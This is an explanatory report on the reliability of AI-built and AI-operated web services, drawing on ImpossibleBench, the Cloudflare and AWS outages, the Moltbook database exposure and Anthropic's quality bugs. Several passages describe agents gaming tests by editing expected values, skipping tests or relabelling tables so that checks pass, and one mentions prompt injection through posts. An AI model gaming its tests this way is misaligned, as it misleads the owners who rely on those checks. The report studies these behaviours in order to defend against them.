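The booking site's double discount could pass such tests easily. Suppose the agent that wrote the discount code also writes unit tests for the price page and the checkout:

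| Case | Price going in | Expected | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price page, seven nights | $1,000 | $900 | $900 | Pass |
| Price page, three nights | $400 | $400 | $400 | Pass |
| Checkout, seven nights | $1,000 | $900 | $900 | Pass |
| Checkout, three nights | $400 | $400 | $400 | Pass |
| Whole booking, seven nights | $1,000 | $900 | $810 | No test |

On the live site, the price page passes $900 to the checkout, which takes off another 10% and charges $810. The tests may run every line of the new code (100% coverage), but none of them gives the checkout a price that already includes the discount. Mutation testing, in which a program introduces errors into the code to check whether the tests catch them, might not reveal the gap either. For example, if the program changed the discount to 20%, the seven-night tests would fail, as they should.

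The owner might then ask the same agent to test a whole booking. The agent might calculate the expected price with the discount applied in both parts, which gives $810, or it might run the program and copy the result into the test. Either way, the test passes, and if someone later corrects the price, the test will fail and break the build.

Perhaps an older test checks that the guest pays the price shown on the page. It fails because the page shows $900 and the checkout charges $810. The right fix is to remove one of the discounts, but an agent told to get the build to pass could instead change the expected amount, allow a difference of up to $100, or skip the test. The build would then pass, and the pipeline would deploy the code.

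Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut that violated it. In one version, based on bugs from real software projects, they slightly altered an expected value, and OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks. Agents used methods such as editing the tests or redefining what "equal" means in the program so that a comparison with the wrong value succeeded.

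The 76% rate applies to tasks where the tests contradict the specification, whereas in ordinary work an agent can usually satisfy both. It was measured on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it doesn't show whether the newest models behave better. An owner can repeat the experiment on the model in use by planting a contradictory test in a copy of the repository and recording whether the agent reports the contradiction or gets around it. Even if the agent reported it in all of 20 attempts, its true cheating rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

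The owner can make the pipeline list every changed, skipped or deleted test separately from the rest of the code, and hold the deployment until someone other than the coding agent has approved the list. Forbidding agents to edit tests would not work, because some edits are necessary. For example, a week in this cottage cost $1,000 before the discount, and a test that expects this amount now has to expect $900.

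### Separate authors for code and tests

Google requires this kind of separation from the start. Under a rule that Papapanagiotou and colleagues call "Independent Harnesses", the agent that writes the code must be strictly isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result, because otherwise the tests may repeat the coding agent's assumptions. People who must review several times as much code tend to approve it without reading it properly, so Google's engineers concentrate on the specification, which they write with AI and approve before an agent generates any code.

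On the booking site, the testing agent might receive none of the code and only two sentences: "Stays of seven nights or more cost 10% less. The guest pays the price shown on the page." It would calculate a price of $900 for a $1,000 stay, and the build would fail when the checkout charged $810. If the coding agent has only read access to the test files, it cannot change the expected price.

Isolation stops one agent from copying the other's assumption, but two agents that run on the same model may make the same assumption independently. Suppose the cottage also has a $100 cleaning fee. The two sentences don't specify whether the discount covers the fee. If the owner meant the discount to apply only to the nights, the guest should pay $1,000. If both agents apply it to the whole bill, the guest pays $990 and every test passes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

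The effect on the error rate can be large. Let $p$ be the probability that the coding agent misreads a specification, and $s$ the probability that the testing agent then misreads it in the same way. A mistake gets through with probability

$$p \times s$$

Suppose the coding agent misreads 2% of specifications. If the testing agent repeats the mistake only 2% of the time, one change in 2,500 passes its tests despite being wrong. If the two agents share a model and the testing agent repeats the mistake half the time, one change in 100 does, which is 25 times as many.

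Using a different company's model to write the tests should reduce $s$, but by an unknown amount, because models are trained on much the same public text and any reader can misunderstand an ambiguous sentence. For important values such as prices, the owner can supply the expected answers. Working out ten prices by hand, including stays of exactly six and seven nights and one with a cleaning fee, would take a few minutes, and they would need revising only when the price list changes. The pipeline can run each one through a complete booking and block the deployment if the guest would be charged a different amount.

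## Automatic deployment without AI: the Cloudflare and AWS outages of late 2025

Build pipelines test code before it goes live, but a running service also depends on files and settings that other programs produce all day. In late 2025, such programs caused long outages at two companies that many websites rely on: AWS and Cloudflare, which runs an edge network in hundreds of cities. No AI agent was operating the systems in either outage. The automation followed fixed rules, so the outages show risks that companies already face before they add an AI model. Nobody appears to have replayed these outages with an agent in charge, so any judgement about whether one would have helped rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

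### Cloudflare, 18 November: a file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a website request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model only scores requests and cannot change the network. A "feature file" lists the traits of a request that the model considers. Bots change their behaviour often, so a database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to the whole network.

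Cloudflare (2025), in its post-mortem *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions:

1. Engineers changed the permissions so that the query could also see the tables of a second database, called r0.
2. The query did not specify which database to read, so it now returned duplicate rows from r0.
3. The duplicates pushed the file over 200 features, the most that the Bot Management software could load.
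4. The program that handles customers' traffic had no way to continue without the file. It crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that the limit exists because the software reserves memory for 200 features in advance, and normal use was only about 60. Doubling 60 gives 120, so the duplication as usually described does not quite explain how the file exceeded the limit.

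| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route some internal services around the failing program |
| 13:37 | Engineers identify the feature file as the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop the production and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | An older file restores most traffic |
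| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Detection took three minutes, but diagnosis took another two hours and six minutes, partly because the permission change reached the database cluster gradually. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a part of the cluster with the new permissions, and a good file otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered by itself when a good file arrived, and failed again. A faulty setting normally stays faulty until somebody corrects it, so the engineers suspected a huge attack arriving in waves. OSTechNix's *Cloudflare Outage 2025 Explained* recounts that Cloudflare's external status page went down at the same time by coincidence, and some staff concluded that an attacker was targeting several systems.

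An AI agent operating the network might have found the cause sooner by searching the log of recent changes, since the permission change was made 23 minutes before the first errors. It might also have wrongly suspected an attack, as the engineers did, just as agents in SREGym were misled by harmless disturbances. It could then have tightened the security rules and blocked real visitors.

The alternating files would also have undermined an agent's check on its own repair. Suppose half the cluster had the new permissions and the agent made a useless change. There was a 50% chance that the next file would be good and the errors would stop anyway. In general, if a share $f$ of the cluster produces bad files and the agent waits for $k$ files, the chance that a useless repair looks successful is

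$$(1-f)^k$$

After five files, or 25 minutes, this falls to about 3% for $f = 0.5$. An agent that stopped as soon as the alert cleared would often have reported success and left the fault in place.

### AWS, 19 and 20 October: a missing address

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells and also uses for many of its own systems. Programs reach it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine fails, so AWS maintains them automatically.

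AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program. A DNS Planner regularly makes a new plan of which load balancers should receive traffic. Three DNS Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, apply the plans independently so that the work continues if one of them fails. On the night of 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other in the N. Virginia region. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

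1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and begins to update the records. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner produces many newer plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to every record.
3. A reaches DynamoDB's main record and overwrites plan 150 with plan 100. A had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
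4. B deletes plans much older than its own, including plan 100. This removes every address from DynamoDB's main record.
5. Because the active plan no longer exists, none of the Enactors can apply another one.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which the processes act. If A had compared the plan numbers again in the same operation that changed the record, it could not have overwritten the newer plan. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have kept the addresses even after the overwrite.

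In a conference talk transcribed as *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team describes a race between three Enactors, whereas the written summary mentions two. *Surfing Complexity* (2025), Lorin Hochstein's blog about software failures, points out the irony that AWS ran several Enactors to make the service more reliable, when the race could not have happened with only one.

| Time (PDT) | Event | Time since start |
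|---|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's main record loses its addresses | 0 |
| 20 October, 12:38 AM | Engineers identify DNS as the source | 50 min |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes repair important internal tools | 1 h 27 min |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records | 2 h 37 min |
| 5:28 AM | New virtual servers begin to start again | 5 h 40 min |
| 2:20 PM | AWS's stated end of the event | 14 h 32 min |
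| 21 October, 4:05 AM | Engineers restore the last affected Redshift data warehouses | 28 h 17 min |

AWS does not say when the first alarm went off, but says its teams began investigating immediately. The DNS repair took under three hours, and most of the remaining delay came from systems that could not handle the recovery.

The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a "lease" on each one, which it must renew every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts expired before it could finish them, and it stopped making progress. For example, if 100,000 servers needed leases, the program could process 100 a second, and each attempt expired after five minutes, it would complete 30,000 in time. The other 70,000 would rejoin the queue, where new requests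 would add to the load.

AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the machines to empty their queues. An AI agent might have found this solution sooner, but one limited to a fixed list of approved repairs might not have been able to use it. An agent that kept retrying server launches would have made the queues longer.

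Automatic health checks caused further trouble. They tested new servers whose network connections were not ready, counted them as failed, removed them and then brought them back when the next test passed. This overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of data centres, which took working capacity out of service. Engineers disabled that switch at 9:36 AM and restored it in the afternoon. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* concludes that automation caused the outage and made recovery harder, and asks what will happen when AI agents amplify faults in the same way. An AI agent that relied on the health checks would have removed the same servers. One that compared the check results with customers' traffic might have noticed the mistake. A fixed limit on how much capacity the checks can remove might also have reduced the damage,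 and AWS chose this solution.

### Checking what another program has produced

Cloudflare's software trusted the feature file because it came from another Cloudflare system. If customers had been able to upload the file, a programmer would probably have anticipated one with too many entries and handled it. AWS's customer support site had a similar gap. It could bypass an internal account service that failed to respond, but during the October outage that service returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers as a result.

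Validation means checking the content of such input before using it. For the feature file, a program could have counted the entries, looked for duplicates and compared the size with that of the previous file. The program also needs a rule for what to do if a check fails. In its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, Cloudflare admits that it should have let traffic through with less accurate bot detection. Its systems now "fail stale" where possible, meaning they keep using the last good configuration. Otherwise they "fail open", letting requests through, or "fail closed", blocking them.

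Whether to fail open or closed depends on what the file controls. If the booking site loses its list of suspected bots, it can fail open and accept a few unwanted visitors. It should fail closed if it loses the file listing which staff may read guest records, because failing open would expose the records.

An operating agent would be a poor replacement for the basic checks. The feature file changes 288 times a day, and a line of code can check its length against the limit of 200 every time with very little computation. A language model might sometimes miss the problem, since it could misread duplicated data, as the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested misread partial data. An agent could be more useful beforehand, searching the code for inputs that nobody validates. But neither an agent nor a rule can detect a wrong value, such as the double discount in a price file with the right number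 of rows, without something to compare it with.

### Sending a change to everyone at once

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically returned to the old version if certain measurements worsened. But changes to configuration, which includes settings and files such as the feature list, reached 90% of servers within seconds.

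This difference caused another outage on 5 December, two and a half weeks after the first. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how engineers were urgently trying to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for websites. They released the protection gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool did not support it. They did not need the tool, so they disabled it with a kill switch for misbehaving rules, and that command went to the whole network at once.

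The engineers had used the kill switch before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that starts another set of rules. The program correctly skipped the rule, then crashed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for years. For some 25 minutes, the crash affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Emergency controls such as Google's "Red Button" are also software, so they need testing too.

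Staged rollout limits the damage even if nobody knows what is wrong with a change. If stage $i$ covers a share $s_i$ of the traffic and serves a faulty version for $t_i$ minutes, the total harm in minutes of full outage is

$$H = \sum_i s_i t_i$$

Cloudflare's November outage lasted 182 minutes from the first errors to the main repair, so the harm was equivalent to at most 182 minutes of full outage. If the bad file had first gone to 1% of traffic, and Cloudflare had detected it in three minutes and withdrawn it in another three, the harm would have been equivalent to 0.06 minutes of full outage, or under four seconds.

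A small site benefits less from a staged rollout, because few guests use the new version in the first stage. If a fault affects 5% of bookings and that stage includes ten bookings, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A fault that produces no error, such as the double discount, can pass through every stage.

Cloudflare reported on 1 May 2026 that it had completed its plan. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them if the measurements worsen. Cloudflare writes that most of its internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly. Changes to the system that runs customers' own programs go to free customers first and reach the most critical traffic more slowly.

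Cloudflare has also turned its engineering rules into a "Codex", which AI reviewers apply to new code. One rule forbids the shortcut that crashed the traffic program in November, and a person must also review any code that violates it. Cloudflare claims that enforcing the rules earlier would have prevented both global outages, but it wrote them after the outages and has not published how many violations the AI reviewers miss.

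The engineers chose the fast channel because the security flaw was urgent. An AI agent with write access to both channels might have done the same and caused the same damage. Staged deployment protects against bad changes from both engineers and agents, provided that the agent cannot bypass it.

### February 2026: an automated clean-up replaces a manual step

The plan also aimed to replace risky manual work with safe automation, and on 20 February 2026 one of these replacements caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet so that traffic can reach them. When a customer wanted to remove a block of addresses, called a prefix, staff did this by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026) confirm in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the faulty program was meant to automate this task.

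The program regularly queried an API for the prefixes awaiting deletion. It included the setting `pending_delete` but gave it no value, where the API needed one such as "true". The API therefore ignored the setting and returned every prefix, and the program began to delete them. The programmer had written a limit into the query, but the two programs handled it differently. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, at first took this for the familiar mistake of forgetting to limit a database query.

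The clean-up program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes in 50 minutes. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in about three and a quarter hours. No automatic check paused it between batches, but it worked gradually enough for engineers to notice errors on one of Cloudflare's own websites and stop it. The test data had not been realistic enough to expose the bug, and the tests covered a customer removing a prefix but not a program doing so on its own.

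An employee handling one customer's request manually would have had no reason to delete the prefixes of a thousand others. This protection was unwritten, so Cloudflare needed to make it an explicit limit when it automated the task. Cloudflare has since planned a circuit breaker that would stop withdrawals if they are too fast or too broad.

An agent performing the clean-up might have identified the list as suspicious because every customer apparently wanted to leave on the same day. It might also have accepted the list without checking, like the agent at PocketOS, since the API reported no error. A limit of, for example, ten deletions an hour without approval would have stopped both the fixed program and a careless agent.

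### When the repair tools depend on what has failed

Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products. This slowed its engineers during the November and December outages, because security checks kept some of them from the tools they needed. In November, customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's dashboard also could not use it to route their traffic away from the broken network. Logging in required passing Turnstile, Cloudflare's check for automated visitors, which was down.

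Engineers call this a circular dependency because the repair depends on a system that will not work until the repair is done. AWS's engineers also had to restore internal tools before they could finish restoring DynamoDB, and AWS customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours.

In February, Cloudflare told customers that they could restore their addresses themselves in the dashboard. That worked for many, but the clean-up had also deleted settings that some of the addresses needed. Laravel (2026), which runs a hosting service for web applications, reports that it tried at about 19:40 UTC and found the option unavailable. It regained full service at 21:57, ending a disruption of about three hours and 15 minutes. The last customers waited until 23:03, when engineers finished sending the missing settings to every machine on Cloudflare's edge network. The outage lasted five hours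 and seven minutes by Tuber and Trumic's timeline, an hour less than the total they state.

Cloudflare has since created backup routes into 18 important services. Before, only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it reached few tools. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 employees practised using the new routes.

During Cloudflare's November outage, the booking site's owner was locked out of the dashboard, but customers could still make changes with an API token. An operating agent that already held one could have kept working. In the AWS outage, the service that issues temporary credentials returned errors for almost an hour and a half. An agent that receives its access on demand, as Google recommends, might have been unable to act during that time. Standing credentials are more dependable in such an emergency, though they are more dangerous on an ordinary day. One compromise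 is to keep an emergency credential offline, where a person can reach it but the agent cannot.

The agent also depends on its model, so if the model's provider uses the same edge network or cloud region as the booking site, one outage can disable both the agent and the site. The owner therefore needs a way to redirect the site's domain name without using the agent or the edge network's login page. This might be an account with a separate DNS provider and printed instructions, which the owner can test on a spare domain.

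## Moltbook: a working website with an open database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment while people watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Three days later, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read its private data and rewrite its posts. This serious security failure did not disrupt the site for its users, whereas Cloudflare's November failure caused an outage that an automated test caught within three minutes.

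### How much of the site an AI ran

According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, Schlicht wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for Moltbook. He had an idea for the architecture, and AI turned it into a program. This is vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want and an AI model writes it. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Schlicht's agent, Clawd Clawderberg, built the site on his instructions. Schlicht told the talk show TBPN that he had vibe-coded it over a weekend.

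It is less clear who ran the site after the launch. Schlicht told TBPN that agents using Moltbook had set up a board for reporting bugs, and said "we're able to fix it really quickly". He did not say whether "we" included his agent, or whether a person approved each fix. Gal Nagli, who investigated the site for Wiz, said in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) that it was vibe-coded with "zero human touch", but he was an outsider describing how it was built. Wiz reported the problem to a maintainer through a direct message on X.

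The first-hand sources therefore confirm that AI wrote the code, but they don't confirm that an agent running the site changed the live version without approval. Moltbook shows what can happen when nobody checks the access settings of an AI-built site. An agent allowed to change such a site could leave the same gap each time it added a table.

### A public key and missing rules

On many websites, the browser sends requests to the company's own program, which checks what the visitor may see and fetches it from the database. Moltbook instead let the browser query its database directly, through an API from Supabase, the company hosting the database. The browser needs the database's address and a key to do this, so the site sent both to every visitor in its JavaScript files. Wiz found them within minutes of opening the site.

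Supabase designed the key to be public, so its exposure was not a failure in itself. The key does little more than identify the project, and the database has to protect the data. Supabase's *Securing your API* describes two layers of access control. A grant determines whether a role, such as "logged-out visitor" or "logged-in user", can reach a table. Row-level access rules (Row Level Security, or RLS) then determine which rows that role can read or change. On the booking site, a grant would let logged-in guests reach the bookings table, and a rule would limit each guest to their own bookings.

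In simplified form, user $u$ can access row $r$ of table $T$ if

$$G(u,T) \land \big(\lnot R(T) \lor P(u,r)\big)$$

$G$ means the user's role has a grant for the table, $R$ means row-level security is switched on, and $P$ means a row-level rule permits access to this row. If row-level security is off, the grant alone is enough. If it is on but nobody has written any rules, $P$ is false for every row and ordinary users see nothing.

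At the time, Supabase automatically gave logged-out visitors permission to read and write each new table. The safety of the data therefore depended on row-level security rules, which Moltbook did not have.

Wiz tested this by requesting the names and API tokens of three agents, using only the public key. The database returned them, whereas with row-level rules in place it would have returned an empty list or an error. The researchers then asked for tables that did not exist, and the error messages suggested the names of real ones. Using these names and a query that returned the API's structure, they mapped the whole database and found about 4.75 million exposed records.

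| Data | Amount | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' API tokens | 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
| Email addresses | About 35,000 | Collect addresses that users expected to stay private |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, including OpenAI keys that some contained |
| Public posts | All | Rewrite them |

The 1.5 million tokens belonged to the agents of only about 17,000 people. Reports of the email count differ. Carrier Management (2026) gives more than 6,000 owners' addresses. The figures are probably compatible, because Wiz also found 29,631 addresses in a separate table of people who had signed up for a future product, which brings the total to roughly 35,600.

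The write access was arguably more dangerous than the leak, because thousands of agents read Moltbook's posts and a stranger could have put a prompt injection into a popular one. On the booking site, the same access would let a stranger change a cottage's price or cancel someone's stay.

### Four repairs in three hours

Moltbook responded quickly once Wiz had made contact, but the first repair left much of the database open.

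| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts the maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables for agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks these changes |
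| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

An owner who checked only the reported table at 23:29 would have concluded that the problem was over, 91 minutes too early. The repairs followed Wiz's discoveries table by table. But the database records which tables have row-level rules turned on, so a single query at the start could have listed every table without them. Rules that are on can still allow too much access, so the owner would also have needed to test them.

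Closing the tables also does not cancel tokens that have already been copied. Wiz's timeline does not mention the 1.5 million tokens being replaced, and only the owners of the leaked OpenAI keys could revoke those keys. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed but does not say whether anyone else had taken a copy. At least one other person, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly, had discovered the open database independently, and 404 Media reported it.

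### Why no alarm went off

Moltbook's failure closely fits the definition of a silent failure. The pages loaded, agents could post, and a stranger who requested private data received a valid response, which the system would count as a success. Nothing would have raised the error rate, either for the whole site or for any group of visitors. Unlike PocketOS's customers, Moltbook's users had no missing data to notice.

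Unusual traffic would also have been a weak sign of theft. If each request returned 1,000 rows, a thief could have copied all 4.75 million records in 4,750 requests. Schlicht said millions of people were visiting the site, and its traffic was growing so fast that there was hardly a normal level to compare with.

Moltbook's users were unusually good at reporting faults. According to Schlicht, an agent whose request failed could post the error message on the bug board, which made the problem easy to fix. But this works only for requests that fail, so an agent that successfully retrieved its own profile had nothing to report, even though a stranger could have retrieved the same profile along with the agent's token.

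### The logged-out access test

A logged-out access test requests private data with the public key but no login, and fails if any data comes back. Wiz ran such a test when it requested three tokens. Schlicht or his agent could have made the same request before the launch, and the first reply would have shown that the database was open.

The booking site's owner could have a program run a fuller version after every deployment:

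1. Get the list of tables from the database itself, so that the test includes new ones. A list in the test code could easily have missed Moltbook's table for its future product.
2. Put an invented record in each private table. Row-level rules normally hide rows without causing an error, so a protected table and an open but empty one can both return an empty list.
3. Request each invented record from a machine outside the company, using only the public key. If any of them comes back, the test fails.
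4. Try to change each record, then look at it with the owner's login. A blocked change may report success with no rows altered, so the reply alone is not enough. Do the same with an invented record in each public table that strangers should be able to read but not edit.
5. Log in as one test guest and request another test guest's booking.

Step 4 would have revealed the posts that remained open after Moltbook's second repair. Using invented records also keeps the test from damaging real data. Wiz checked write access by changing an existing post, and could not change it back because Moltbook had closed the hole by then. Step 5 matters because anyone can create an account on a booking site, so a rule that only requires a login gives guests' records little protection.

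The owner has to decide which tables are public. If the agent that builds the site also sets the expected results, it could label the guest table "public" to make the test pass, much as agents in ImpossibleBench edited their tests. The test covers only the database API, so guests' passport scans in a separate file store would need their own test.

### How common the fault is

Nagli told Nolan that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. He gave no number, and Wiz sells security products.

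*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined a collection of vibe-coded software, mostly web applications, of which just over 11% were publicly deployed. Of those deployed, 91.0% had at least one vulnerability. About 66% of the vulnerabilities it identified were of high or critical severity. They were concentrated in broken access control (the category that includes missing row-level rules), authentication failures, and injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command.

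The 91% covers every kind of vulnerability, so it gives only an upper limit for the share of sites with an open database. It also says little about how often AI makes a mistake in any one place. If an application has $k$ parts and each is vulnerable with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one vulnerability is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 100 parts, this reaches 91% when $p$ is only 2.4%. According to the paper, people often use vibe coding to build large applications quickly. A large application written by people would also have many places for a mistake, so a fair comparison would need human-written sites of similar size and age.

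Nearly all the changes in working conditions tested in the paper reduced vulnerabilities to some degree. The most effective were prompting the agent for production-ready software and using a security-hardened harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and limits. But different causes needed different remedies, so neither replaces a test of the finished site. An individual owner does not need to know the exact rate, because a test that takes a few minutes would be worthwhile even if only one site in a hundred had an open database.

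### Supabase's new default

Supabase had begun to offer safer settings before Moltbook launched. In its review of 2025, Supabase (2026) admits that row-level rules can be complex for developers new to them. It also reports that customers starting a project could switch off the direct database API or limit what it exposes. These settings were optional, so they helped only people who knew they needed them.

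Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), published on 28 April, announced that new tables would no longer be reachable through the API until someone issued an explicit grant. Supabase told customers that this would become the default for new projects on 30 May and apply to all existing projects on 30 October.

Supabase explains that when it launched, a person reviewed each change to a database's structure and switched on the rules for new tables. The old default relied on someone doing this. Cloudflare lost a similar unwritten protection when a program took over removing customers' addresses. A hurried programmer could also forget the rules, but an owner who never looks at the database has no reason to think of them.

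In the formula above, $G$ now starts as false. If the builder of a site forgets the access settings, the page that needs the table shows an error. Somebody will probably notice it, whereas the same mistake caused no visible error under the old default.

However, it does not switch on the row-level rules. The error message includes the exact command that grants the missing access, such as permission for logged-out visitors to read the table. An agent told to get the page working may run only that command, which would open every row to the public if the rules are still off. The page would then load, again with no error to reveal the problem. Supabase's instructions to customers include the commands for row-level rules after the grants, but the agent has to run those too.

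The announcement concerns new tables. For existing ones, Supabase tells owners to use the Security Advisor in its dashboard, so a table that was already open may stay open until someone checks the advisor or tests access while logged out.

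## When the operating model gets worse: Anthropic's quality failures of 2025 and 2026

The agent running the booking site can work worse this week than last even if the owner checks the site's tables, tests and backups. Such agents normally send each step of their work to a model on a provider's computers. The provider can change the model, send requests to different servers or introduce a bug, and the site's code and settings will look the same. The requests still succeed, so the telemetry looks normal too.

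Such a fault also simultaneously affects every site that uses the model. Suppose 1,000 sites each have an engineer who works badly one day in 100. On a typical day, about ten sites get poor work. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model that works badly one day in 100, they all get poor work on the same day, when anyone they might call for help is busy. On a single site, the same model may write the code, test it and answer alerts, so the fault can affect all three jobs.

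### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models; the models themselves had not changed.

| Bug | Began | Models and share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September, with the rollout to Anthropic's own platform complete by 16 September |
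| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share published | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4; no share published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. The context window is the amount of text a model can handle at one time, and a token is a word or part of a word. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancing sent many more requests to these servers. Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message.

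Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many repairs, because an agent makes many requests during one incident. If it makes 50, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.992^{50}$, or about 33%. Sticky routing would affect fewer incidents, but the agent might get several bad answers in a row during each of them.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

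The third bug was harder to find. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two calculations at different numerical precision gave different results for which token that was. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a flaw in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens. This flaw appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one.

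Suppose an operating agent is writing a command that ends with the name of an environment, and the model gives "staging" a probability of 97%, "production" 2% and everything else 1%. If the software drops "staging", the probability of "production" rises to 67%.

The post-mortem does not give the date on which Anthropic diagnosed each bug, but the status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) narrow the range. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had found and resolved two bugs, and on 12 September that it had identified the root causes of all the reported problems. Anthropic deployed the fix for the routing bug 30 days after the bug began, and customers learned of the full diagnosis after 38 days. Opus users probably heard about problems earlier, because Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions a previous report of bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours,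 which fits the corrupted output of 25 to 28 August.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause.

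Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a model writes a wrong command, reads the error and corrects itself, a test that scores only the final result records a success. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The routing bug would have been hard to detect in its first weeks, even with a good evaluation. Suppose a healthy model passes 95% of single-request tests and every misrouted request fails. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the pass rate falls to 94.2%. Anthropic would have needed more than 5,000 test requests, all sent through the same routing as customers' requests, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

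Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the bad answers. The booking site's owner can read all of the agent's logs and, if they keep the prompts, answers and settings, can give the provider an example to reproduce.

After these failures, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

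### Three product changes in spring 2026

Users complained about Claude's quality again in March 2026, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In force | What internal tests showed | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits on most tasks | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
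| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or staff use | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | No decline in several weeks of tests, then a 3% drop in one evaluation from a broader set | Worse code |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. The company explained the change in a message inside the program and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the new default. An unattended agent might have run for weeks at the lower setting because nobody was there to read the message.

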